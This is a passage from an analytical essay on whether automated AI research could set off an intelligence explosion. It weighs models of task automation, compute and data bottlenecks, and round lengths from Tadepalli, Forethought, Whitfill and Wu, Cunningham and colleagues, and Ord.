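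### The ceiling set by the remaining tasks

If AI did nine-tenths of the work almost instantly and people all moved to the remaining tenth, research would go at most ten times as fast. Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks relies on this limit, which assumes that no task can replace another. That assumption seems too strict. A team with unlimited AI programmers could follow up fifty ideas instead of two, so it would depend less on a senior researcher's judgement about which two are best. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one thing can replace another. At σ = 0, tasks can't replace one another at all. Between 0 and 1, they can to some extent, but research still needs some of every task.

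Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the largest possible speed-up when AI can do a share α (alpha) of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited:

ceiling = (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With 90 percent of tasks automated, the ceiling is 10 if σ is 0. If σ is 0.61, the exponent is −2.56 and the ceiling is about 370.

Nobody has measured σ for AI research. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from a model of automation across the whole economy and considers values from 0 to 0.83. At 0.83, the ceiling with 90 percent automation is about 760,000, which is too high to matter in practice. So even if we knew that AI could do exactly 90 percent of the research, we would know very little about how much the other 10 percent would limit progress.

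### Why both capability and efficiency have to improve

The usual equation for research treats effort as a single quantity, so enough researchers can always make up for a lack of talent. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible and replaces the single quantity with two. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much useful work a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. Writing better code for the same money counts as a gain in efficiency, though most people would call it a gain in capability.

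The table uses his formula with σ at 0.61 to show how many times faster research goes with AI labour than with people alone. It gives the amount of AI labour as a multiple of the human workforce. The number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
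| 90 percent | 11 | 68 | 207 | 370 |
| 99 percent | 11 | 101 | 960 | 134,000 |

If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, the amount of AI labour grows while the share of tasks it can do stays the same, as it does along each row of the table. In the top row, increasing AI labour from 10 to 1,000 times the human workforce raises the speed of research only from 4.3 to 5.8, because people still have to do half the tasks.

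If capability improves and efficiency doesn't, research moves down a column of the table. When AI labour is ten times human labour, the total is eleven times human labour. Research then can't go more than eleven times as fast, however many tasks AI learns to do, because each new task takes chips away from the old ones.

An explosion therefore needs both, and each must improve fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Let A now stand for the general level of AI technology. When A rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η (eta) percent and the share of tasks left to people falls by μ (mu) percent. With λ for duplicated effort and β for the rising difficulty of ideas, as before, the conditions are:

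efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

Efficiency returns are r applied to the cost of running AI researchers. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the long run, the smaller of the two determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

An intelligence explosion does not require fully automated research. Forethought starts from AI systems that can do all AI research. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some of the tasks, but an explosion is still possible if the share they do shrinks quickly enough. Davidson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their network of research sectors. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) rely on that result in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to argue that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion.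 They call the evidence indirect and note that we have no data on which tasks are likely to stay hard to automate.

### How the two returns were estimated

To estimate the returns for efficiency, Tadepalli needs to know how fast AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. He takes a weighted average of four estimates. A study of the prices of openly available models gets half the weight, and it implies a 3.2-fold improvement a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. Two others are based on the compute needed to train language models and image classifiers to a fixed standard, which halved every eight to nine months. The fourth counts only gains that don't depend on the size of the model, which came to 2.6-fold in total over the eleven years from 2012. The average is 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale those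 rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

Small changes in this calculation move the result across the threshold. Without the very low fourth estimate, efficiency returns would be about 1.2. If research effort includes the growing compute used for experiments, they fall to 0.8.

There is no list of all AI research tasks with a tick beside those that AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon:

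1. He ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person and assumes that AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it.
2. The horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. About 46 percent of that growth came from better software, and the rest from more training compute. On fixed chips, the horizon would therefore double about every nine months.
3. He assumes that long tasks thin out in a regular way, known as a Pareto tail, so that each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the work still left to people. His estimate of the fraction is 60 percent.

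If people still did half the work, one doubling would leave them with 20 percent of it, and a second would leave them with 8 percent. This gives capability returns of 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the ceiling about elevenfold.

Tadepalli then drew each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, 200,000 times over.

| | Main estimate | Median of the draws | 95 percent interval | Draws above 1 |
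|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 percent |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 percent |
| Both | | | | 49 percent |

The median for capability is well below the main estimate because the ranges for σ and for the distribution of task lengths lie mostly below the values he chose.

Tadepalli rightly warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose. His finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more reliable. The return on efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of draws. No explosions occurred in the fifth of draws where efficiency improved most slowly, but 85 percent of draws in the fastest fifth produced one.

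The result is compatible with the finding by Cunningham and colleagues that feedback in 2026 is still too weak to sustain itself. They asked how much the next small improvement in AI would help research. Tadepalli's conditions describe where the process ends up if the trends continue, by which time AI would be doing nearly all the tasks.

The model includes only inference compute. It leaves out the chips needed for experiments and for training, and a shortage of either might stop an explosion that is possible in the model. It also treats an AI system with better research judgement than any person as merely more efficient, so it may miss a route to faster progress.

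### How long are the tasks that remain?

The weakest part of the capability estimate is the distribution of task lengths. It relies on METR's test suite, in which people completed 96 of the longer tasks under timed conditions. Tadepalli fitted the tail to the only 15 that took more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. The suite includes 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, but METR has measured times for only five of them.

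He reports other fits, which the next table converts into capability returns while keeping his other inputs the same.

| Tasks used for the fit | Remaining work automated per doubling of the horizon | Capability returns, σ = 0.61 | Capability returns, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR suite, above 1 hour | 30 percent | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| METR suite, above 2 hours | 40 percent | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| METR suite, above 4 hours | 60 percent | 3.5 | 1.4 |
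| Open-source developers' work, above 4 hours | 73 percent | 4.9 | 1.9 |

If σ is 0.61, capability passes the test with every fit. If tasks can't replace one another, it passes only with the two most favourable fits. The bottom row is suspect because METR had asked those developers to submit issues that would take at most two hours.

The suite also contains no timed examples of tasks that take days or weeks. These tasks matter because the best AI systems, according to Chan and colleagues, already complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, so the next few doublings concern the longer ones. METR's self-contained tasks are also a poor guide to how much of a laboratory's work consists of projects lasting months. If such projects make up a large part of the work, each doubling will automate less than 60 percent of what remains.

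Tasks can be hard for reasons other than length. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. If 2 percent of research always needed a person, for whatever reason, the ceiling would stop rising at 50 times today's speed if σ is 0, or about 23,000 times if σ is 0.61. Either limit would end the acceleration, but the second would probably do so too late to matter outside the laboratory.

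### Narrow acceleration

A loop can also sustain itself without making AI better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broad ones that make it useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research. They could improve rapidly on work that is quick to check, such as making a program run faster, while AI improved slowly at work that takes months to judge.

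Broad capabilities will accelerate as well only if better algorithms keep raising them. Suppose the feedback in AI research has a strength of 1.2, where anything above 1 sustains itself. Suppose also that each 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency weakens the effect of further gains on broad capabilities by 0.3 percent, perhaps because suitable training data is scarce. The strength that matters for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9. Algorithms would improve faster and faster, but the percentage growth of broad capabilities would slow down.

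Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, with fast progress in software, games and mathematics and slow progress in messier fields. But this division may not last. An AI system that was good only at improving algorithms might discover one that learns from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data is scarce.

### Growth spurts

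AI may also help with only some of the algorithms that go into a model. Suppose two processes account for equal shares of the cost of training, and AI can make only one of them cheaper. Each time it halves the cost of that process, the total cost falls by less than it did the time before.

| Times AI has halved the cost of one process | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall efficiency | 1 | 1.33 | 1.6 | 1.78 | 2.0 |

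Overall efficiency can at most double, even if the halvings come faster and faster. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. During the spurt, the feedback may pass the test for self-sustaining acceleration, because the test applies only to the present moment. The feedback stops passing once the unassisted process makes up most of the cost. Another spurt can begin if AI learns to help with that process.

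They expect AI to give the biggest boost where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster or finding better ways to prompt it. New network designs take many resources to check because someone has to try them at large scale. A laboratory in the middle of a spurt would find it hard to recognise it as a spurt unless the laboratory kept separate records of where its gains came from.

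### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples but pick slowly. AI agents pick quickly and cheaply but can reach only the low ones. If q is the share of apples within the agents' reach, and H and G measure human and agent effort, the share of apples left on the tree is:

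q × e^(−H − G) + (1 − q) × e^(−H)

More agent effort shrinks the first term towards zero but does not change the second. Suppose that people working alone find half of the remaining improvements each year, and that agents can find 60 percent of them. Even an unlimited number of agents would leave 40 percent unfound, and people alone would take about 16 months to get that far. The agents therefore provide a one-time gain of about 16 months of human work. Running them again finds nothing more, and people still find half of what remains each year.

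Cunningham and Shetty estimate, on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied optimisation problem by as much as a professional would in about a month, though elsewhere in the same essay they say a week. They give several examples. The researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, mostly adjustments to settings, which together made training roughly 11 percent faster. In a public contest to train a model like GPT-2 as quickly as possible, people invented a training method called Muon that cut the time by 21 percent. Builders of much larger models have since adopted it. Two contributions by AI systems to the same contest saved about 1 percent each.

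A better generation of agents can find improvements that the previous one couldn't, which produces another jump in progress. For the process to sustain itself without people, each generation has to find enough new improvements to raise the next generation's ability by more than its own ability rose. That depends on how many improvements are just beyond what current agents can find, which nobody knows. Progress may look smooth from outside even if it happens in jumps, because companies release new models often and people's discoveries create new improvements that agents can make. For instance, after someone invents a method like Muon, an agent can tune the method's settings.

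An apple can be picked only once, whereas the tasks in Tadepalli's model recur. An AI system that can do half the tasks therefore makes research permanently faster in his model, but provides only a one-time gain in the apple-picking model. Each model seems right about a different kind of work. Every experiment needs new code, so an agent that writes it saves time on every experiment, but an existing program can be made only so much faster. Measurements of what agents achieve on a fixed optimisation problem, including METR's with NanoGPT, therefore probably understate the agents' value to a laboratory that keeps starting new projects.

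### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert makes a more sceptical case, drawing on his experience of training language models. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects, he accepts that models are becoming central to their own development. But he expects friction to increase with every added chip and agent, so that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

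One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together without making anything else worse. Lambert attributes over 90 percent of the difficulty of the later stages of training to the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. He also recalls that automated machine learning caused excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, but never changed his job. The comparison with today's agents is rather weak, because those earlier tools searched through options that people had listed, while agents write their own code and propose their own changes.

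Lambert's point about numbers is better. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some can use thirty or forty, but few people could come up with three hundred useful tasks a day. He supports this with Amdahl's law, a computing rule for how much a job speeds up when many processors share it. The law again gives the ceiling for σ = 0, and that ceiling rises if agents learn to assign the tasks too. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same difficulty, but he doesn't explain why it would be as severe for them as for a person who works eight hours a day.

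He also observes that copies of similar models tend to come up with similar ideas. This could be a bigger obstacle than the shortage of managers. In Tadepalli's conditions, both returns are proportional to λ, which falls when researchers duplicate each other's work. His estimates come from human teams. If λ were half as large for many near-identical agents, efficiency returns would drop from 1.07 to about 0.5, far below the threshold, and capability returns would drop from 3.45 to 1.7.

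Lambert thinks AI will automate most engineering and then much routine model research, but he doubts that it will produce the next big change of approach. He thinks top researchers are really paid for their intuition and their ability to manage complexity. AI systems already show some signs of acquiring research judgement. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed, although only in some situations. But choosing well among existing ideas is much easier than thinking of a new approach. People may also keep control of the budget for reasons unrelated to AI's ability. Lambert thinks a company is unlikely to give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of computing power and let them run the research from start to finish.

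## Could a shortage of computing power or data stop the process?

AI systems that ran a company's research from start to finish would still have to share its chips. Suppose a laboratory has a thousand researchers and enough chips for a thousand experiments at a time. If it adds a million AI researchers but no chips, it can still run only a thousand experiments at a time, and nearly all the AI researchers have to wait. The AI researchers also run on chips, which may leave fewer for the experiments.

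While they wait, the new researchers could design better experiments. A sceptic would answer that such gains are limited, and that each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last. Once every experiment was as efficient as possible, progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow however many researchers joined.

### When thinking can replace experiments

The objection depends on whether research labour and experiment compute are substitutes or complements. The elasticity of substitution, σ, used earlier for research tasks, measures this. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. For example, a researcher who can work out in advance that an idea will fail saves the compute needed to test it. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and more of one is of little use without more of the other.

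The usual formula for research effort F, with equal weight on experiment compute E and labour L, is:

F = (½E^m + ½L^m)^(1/m), where m = (σ − 1)/σ

The table uses this formula to show how many times faster research goes when labour grows and compute doesn't.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 320,000 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
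| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Research can go much faster without continuing to accelerate. Labour's share is the percentage rise in F from 1 percent more labour, and progress keeps accelerating on fixed chips only if r times this share exceeds 1. If σ is above 1, the share rises towards 1 as the number of AI researchers grows, and the condition becomes the familiar r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, the share stays at a half in this example, so r has to exceed 2. If σ is 0.83, the share falls to a fifth by the time labour has grown a thousandfold, and r would then have to exceed 5.

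If σ is below 1, the share eventually falls so far that no realistic r is enough. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as research advances, in which case a constant number of human researchers could also produce one. Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive this result in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find.

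### Four laboratories and two answers

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ, using figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If laboratories respond to such a change by buying far more compute per employee, compute can easily substitute for researchers. Across 27 yearly observations, each 1 percent fall in the relative price of compute was associated with a 2.58 percent rise in compute per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, as in the top row of the table.

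They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as computing power got cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value in the bottom row.

One set of accounts can lead to both answers, as a hypothetical laboratory shows. Wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, and the largest training run becomes eight times as big. The laboratory doubles its staff and buys 16 times as much compute.

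| | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price | half | 4 times |
| Quantity | 16 times | 2 times |
| Quantity per employee | 8 times | unchanged |
| Implied σ | 3 | 0 |

The second estimate rests on very weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every laboratory and year. Their number of near-frontier experiments therefore depends on this assumption, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs that year. Using the wrong ratio would bias σ only if the true ratio changed over time, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it did.

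The first estimate has better data, but it isn't very stable either. It falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1, such as 0.89, implies a ceiling. They also point out that if raw compute were the right input, allowing for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer, yet doing so changed it completely. Experiment size therefore probably matters, but these figures can't show how much.

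### Smaller and better experiments

The fullest reply to the objection is Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson. Economists' estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, run from about 0.45 to 0.87 in other industries. Applied to AI research, these values would limit it to between 2 and 100 times its present speed. Davidson thinks a limit below 10 times is implausible and that σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He adds that the estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas a cascade would change it by several orders of magnitude.

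His most important argument is that research depends on experiments, and better algorithms let each experiment use less compute. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs then grow together, so the condition no longer depends on labour's share and is r > 1 again.

A sceptic can answer that the experiments have to keep up with the frontier. On this view, better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because they also make the largest models more capable. Forethought replies that the same argument would wrongly rule out past progress. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving.

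This is good evidence that progress doesn't need a constant supply of near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence that progress would continue with a fixed supply of chips, because every laboratory was also getting more compute each year, and some of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from the extra compute.

AI researchers might also learn what they need from much smaller experiments. If a trial at a thousandth of the frontier's size is informative enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. But as Whitfill and Wu note, a fixed reduction in experiment size doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To overcome the shortage permanently, AI systems would have to keep learning from experiments that are smaller and smaller relative to a full training run.

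They could also choose better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best. Estimates from other industries measure the effect of having more workers, not better ones. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the point is sound because better researchers waste less computing power.

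Davidson's last main argument is that production can adapt over time. A factory that gets more workers but no new machines gains little at first, but over the years it can find methods that make better use of labour. Long-run estimates of σ are therefore closer to 1, and he thinks fast AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. That seems too optimistic, because the systems would need to run some large experiments to find out whether small ones reliably predict their results.

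A σ of 1 may not be enough either. Forethought thinks the returns would be comfortably high enough in that case, but Ho and Whitfill disagree in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They put labour's share at only a third, so r would have to exceed 3, and none of their central estimates is that high.

Davidson gives a 10–40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. A smaller acceleration is more plausible. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60 percent chance that software alone compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

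### How laboratories could find out

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets, and also running scaling tests to check how well algorithms found in small training runs work in large ones. If the algorithms usually work well in large runs too, compute is less of a bottleneck. But testing an algorithm at frontier scale takes enough chips for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

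Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper versions. A laboratory could vary the amount of AI labour on a project instead of moving people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how many times as much progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. If a manager answered 1.2, 1.4 and 2, the product of the first two gains would be 1.68. This is less than the 2 from doubling both, so the inputs would be complements. If the product were more than 2, they would be substitutes. Managers may guess poorly, but their answers would be evidence about σ from the people who choose between staff and chips.

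### Algorithms that need large training runs

A company with a fixed stock of chips also can't keep making its training runs larger, and much past progress in algorithms may have depended on that growth. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more computing power it then needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements raised efficiency less than twofold, and all those tested raised it less than tenfold together.

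They then trained models of several sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. Most didn't, but the gain from switching to the Transformer grew a great deal. The Transformer is the network design behind today's language models, and it replaced an older one called the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend suggests that a Transformer is about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at the computing budgets of 2017, and that even an early Transformer is 352 times as efficient at those of 2023.

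A better balance between model size and the amount of training text adds a further factor of 3.7, again mostly at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88 percent of that gain.

These totals are extrapolations. The largest model tested had 29 million weights, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's, so a small error in the trend would become a large one at frontier scale. A factor of 6.5 also remains unexplained, and might come from better data or many small improvements.

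If the finding holds, estimates of r from past growth may be too high for a company with a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort triples each year, the lower figure gives an r of 0.37. In the earlier calibration, that would cut the loop's strength from 0.6 to 0.2, when it needs a strength of 1 to sustain itself.

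The small-scale figure is probably too pessimistic, though. A company that stopped adding chips could still do very large training runs. If someone had invented the Transformer on the chips of 2023, they would have got the whole 352-fold gain at once. A fixed stock of chips only stops existing inventions from becoming more valuable each year. Progress would then depend on finding new inventions, and Gundlach and colleagues find that big ones are rare.

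The results of Gundlach and colleagues only partly support Forethought's hope for small experiments. Most of the improvements they tested work about equally well at the scales they tried, so a small trial is a fair test of those, but it would have badly understated the most valuable one. They also warn that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale, and a laboratory that tested only small models would reject them.

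Cunningham and colleagues counter that laboratories favoured such algorithms because their compute was growing. Academic laboratories already look for designs that do more with a fixed amount of compute, and an AI system with a fixed set of chips might do much more of this searching.

The record gives this only limited support. Academics have been short of compute for years, so they had every reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, yet Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold at small scale over the whole period. But they mostly tested methods that were later used in large models, so they could easily have missed a method that helped only small ones.

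### Is better data the real source of progress?

Researchers usually define algorithmic progress as any improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain, which includes gains from better training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that data accounts for a large part of it. The main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which Millidge says has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of machine-generated mathematics, code and questions similar to those in the tests.

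Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence, and proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same computing power. Patel and Han later did this on a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), using published training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains partly overlapped, so the combined gain was about 15-fold.

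Their test used small models and fairly easy questions, most of them multiple-choice. Filtering may matter less for large models, which can also learn from mediocre text. Much of the work on model design has also gone into making huge training runs possible, and experiments this small can't measure the benefit of that work. So the result supports Millidge for small models, but it's uncertain whether the same holds for frontier models.

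If data did drive much of the progress, automated researchers could speed it up for a while. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's comment that much of this work consists of trying different data and checking how the model performs, which automated researchers could do. But most of the datasets Patel and Han compared are selections from the same crawl of the web, and selecting from it again can bring only limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues also regard better filtering as a one-time boost.

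They expect the data used later in training, such as reinforcement learning environments, to be easier to expand. These environments are programs that give a model a task and score its attempts. Millidge describes some that copy websites such as Amazon almost exactly, along with recordings of people using them. He thinks the need for so much handmade material suggests that models still lack a basic ability to learn, and he doubts that covering every human skill this way could suddenly lead to superintelligence.

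AI systems could build many of these environments themselves, at least where a program can check the answers. This weakens his point about cost. AI research partly meets this condition, since a program can measure whether a change makes training faster. But each attempt requires training a model, so a shortage of data about AI research easily becomes a shortage of chips.

Other skills, such as running a company or treating patients, need evidence that a data centre can't produce alone. A simulated patient is only as accurate as its designer's understanding of the illness. A lack of such data would not stop AI from getting better at AI research, but it could produce the narrow acceleration described earlier, with fast progress in software and slow progress elsewhere. Better algorithms might learn more from the same data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most past algorithmic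 progress made this kind of improvement, which would make a shortage of data less serious.

### Which shortages would slow a cascade, and which would end it?

If efficiency kept improving, a shortage of chips for running AI researchers would slow a cascade but not end it, because each gain would let the same chips run more researchers. Running out of new web text would also probably only slow it, since AI systems can make much of the data they need for programming and mathematics.

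A shortage of chips for experiments is more serious. If small experiments remain informative, the shortage would slow research but still let it accelerate. If finding new algorithms keeps requiring experiments close to the size of the largest models, research could still become several times faster, but would approach a ceiling and then slow down as ideas got harder to find. A fixed amount of training compute would end the cascade in a similar way if new algorithms kept needing larger runs to be useful.

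The evidence that size matters is stronger than the evidence that nothing can replace it. A long cascade on a fixed supply of chips therefore seems doubtful, but a short one remains quite possible. More chips could restart a stalled cascade, but only as fast as companies can build and power data centres.

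## How quickly could the rounds follow one another, and where would they end?

The growth equations used so far leave out delays. In an equation such as dA/dt = kA^p, a gain in capability speeds up research the instant it occurs. In practice, a better training method speeds up research only after someone has used it to train a model and put that model to work. Ord uses the term "generation time", borrowed from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear reactions, for the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop. He argues that the generation time largely determines how explosive self-improvement could be.

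### Rounds instead of a smooth curve

The delay between rounds doesn't always matter. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl of feedback grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. Nobody hears the steps, so a smooth equation describes the howl well. Steps of several months matter much more in a process that might last only a year or two.

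Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square. If every gain takes effect immediately, capability becomes infinite after one year. If gains take effect only at the end of each round, the result depends on how long the rounds are.

| Length of a round | 1 year | 3 months | 1 month | No delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability after one year | 2 | 3.7 | 6.9 | no finite value |

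Even if each round takes a year, capability grows from 2 to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after five years. But it is still finite on any given date, because only finitely many rounds have happened by then and each adds a finite amount. Ord shows that this holds for any formula for the gain, as long as rounds can't get shorter than some fixed minimum.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

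Growth is super-exponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential. With the equation dA/dt = kA^p, all super-exponential growth also reaches infinity at a definite date, which makes the two look like the same thing. Ord shows that they aren't. His simplest example is:

dA/dt = A × log(A)

Here the percentage growth rate keeps rising, but only as fast as the logarithm of A. Starting from 2.7, capability reaches 15 after one unit of time, about 1,600 after two and about 500 million after three, and it never becomes infinite. Ord suggests that such an equation might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of that number. Their total output is then proportional to A × log(A).

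Growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite is rare in smooth equations. Any rise in the difficulty of finding ideas could easily push growth out of this narrow range. If rounds have a fixed length, however, such growth is the normal result whenever gains rise more than proportionally with capability.

Shrinking doubling times don't prove that growth is hyperbolic, although hyperbolic growth requires them. Suppose some measure of capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, then 30 percent, and so on. After a year it has risen about 310-fold, but even if the pattern continues, it never becomes infinite.

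Doubling time depends on both how long a round takes and how much it improves capability. If successive three-month rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time falls from three months to about 11 days, even though each round still takes three months.

### What infinity would require

Ord's main theorem concerns a process made of separate rounds. If T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are the lengths of the rounds, capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if:

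1. T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

Ord names the first requirement after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose runner has to complete infinitely many ever-shorter stages. The rounds must shrink fast enough for their total length to stay finite, and shrinking towards zero doesn't guarantee this. If they last a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, a thousand rounds take 7.5 years, a million take 14.4, and the total eventually passes any number of years. If they instead last a year, then a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into less than 20 months.

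In that second case, growth can be infinite even if the gains get smaller. For example, if the first round adds one unit of capability, the next a half, the next a third, and so on, the gains add up to infinity. In the first case, no finite gains are large enough, however fast they grow. So infinite growth depends mainly on how quickly the rounds get shorter, and much less on how much each one achieves.

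The robotics researcher Hans Moravec had found the same threshold for computer speed. When machines design their own successors, progress reaches infinity at a finite date if successive generations are 1, 4, 9 and 16 times as fast as the first, but not if they are 1, 2, 3 and 4 times as fast.

### A floor under Solomonoff's rounds

Solomonoff's 1985 example, in which AI systems speed up their own computers, meets both of Ord's requirements. Each doubling in speed takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

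Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new chips. The first four rounds still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later round takes three months. The table gives computing speed as a multiple of its starting value, for several minimum round lengths.

| Shortest possible round | After 3 years | After 3 years 9 months | After 4 years | After 5 years |
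|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 16 | no finite value | no finite value |
| 1 month | 4 | 16 | 64 | 262,144 |
| 3 months | 4 | 16 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 year | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

If each doubling takes at least three months, speed after four years is 32 times its starting value instead of infinite, and it then doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold a year. This is still very fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth. The first 45 months are identical to Solomonoff's original series, so an observer could not have predicted from them that growth would become exponential.

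The table assumes that every round doubles speed. If later rounds multiplied speed by larger factors, growth could remain super-exponential despite the floor. If each round added only a fixed amount of speed, growth would eventually become linear.

### From seconds to decades

AI development contains many loops, which take vastly different amounts of time to complete. An agent can redesign its own scaffold, or harness, within seconds. Designing a better process for pretraining, the long main stage of a model's training, takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, could take decades.

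A very short loop doesn't mean that AI as a whole could improve that quickly. Ord thinks the fast loops cover such a small part of what makes a good AI researcher that they would soon run out of gains if nothing else changed. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold might find some useful changes, but the underlying model stays the same. When a slow round produces a much better model, new scaffolds become worth trying, so the fast loop probably makes most of its gains in a burst after each slow round.

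As AI speeds up some parts of a round, the parts it doesn't speed up come to take most of the time. Suppose a new model takes nine months of research followed by three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast and training takes as long as before, the round shrinks from 12 months to 3.9. Even if the research took no time, the round would still take three months.

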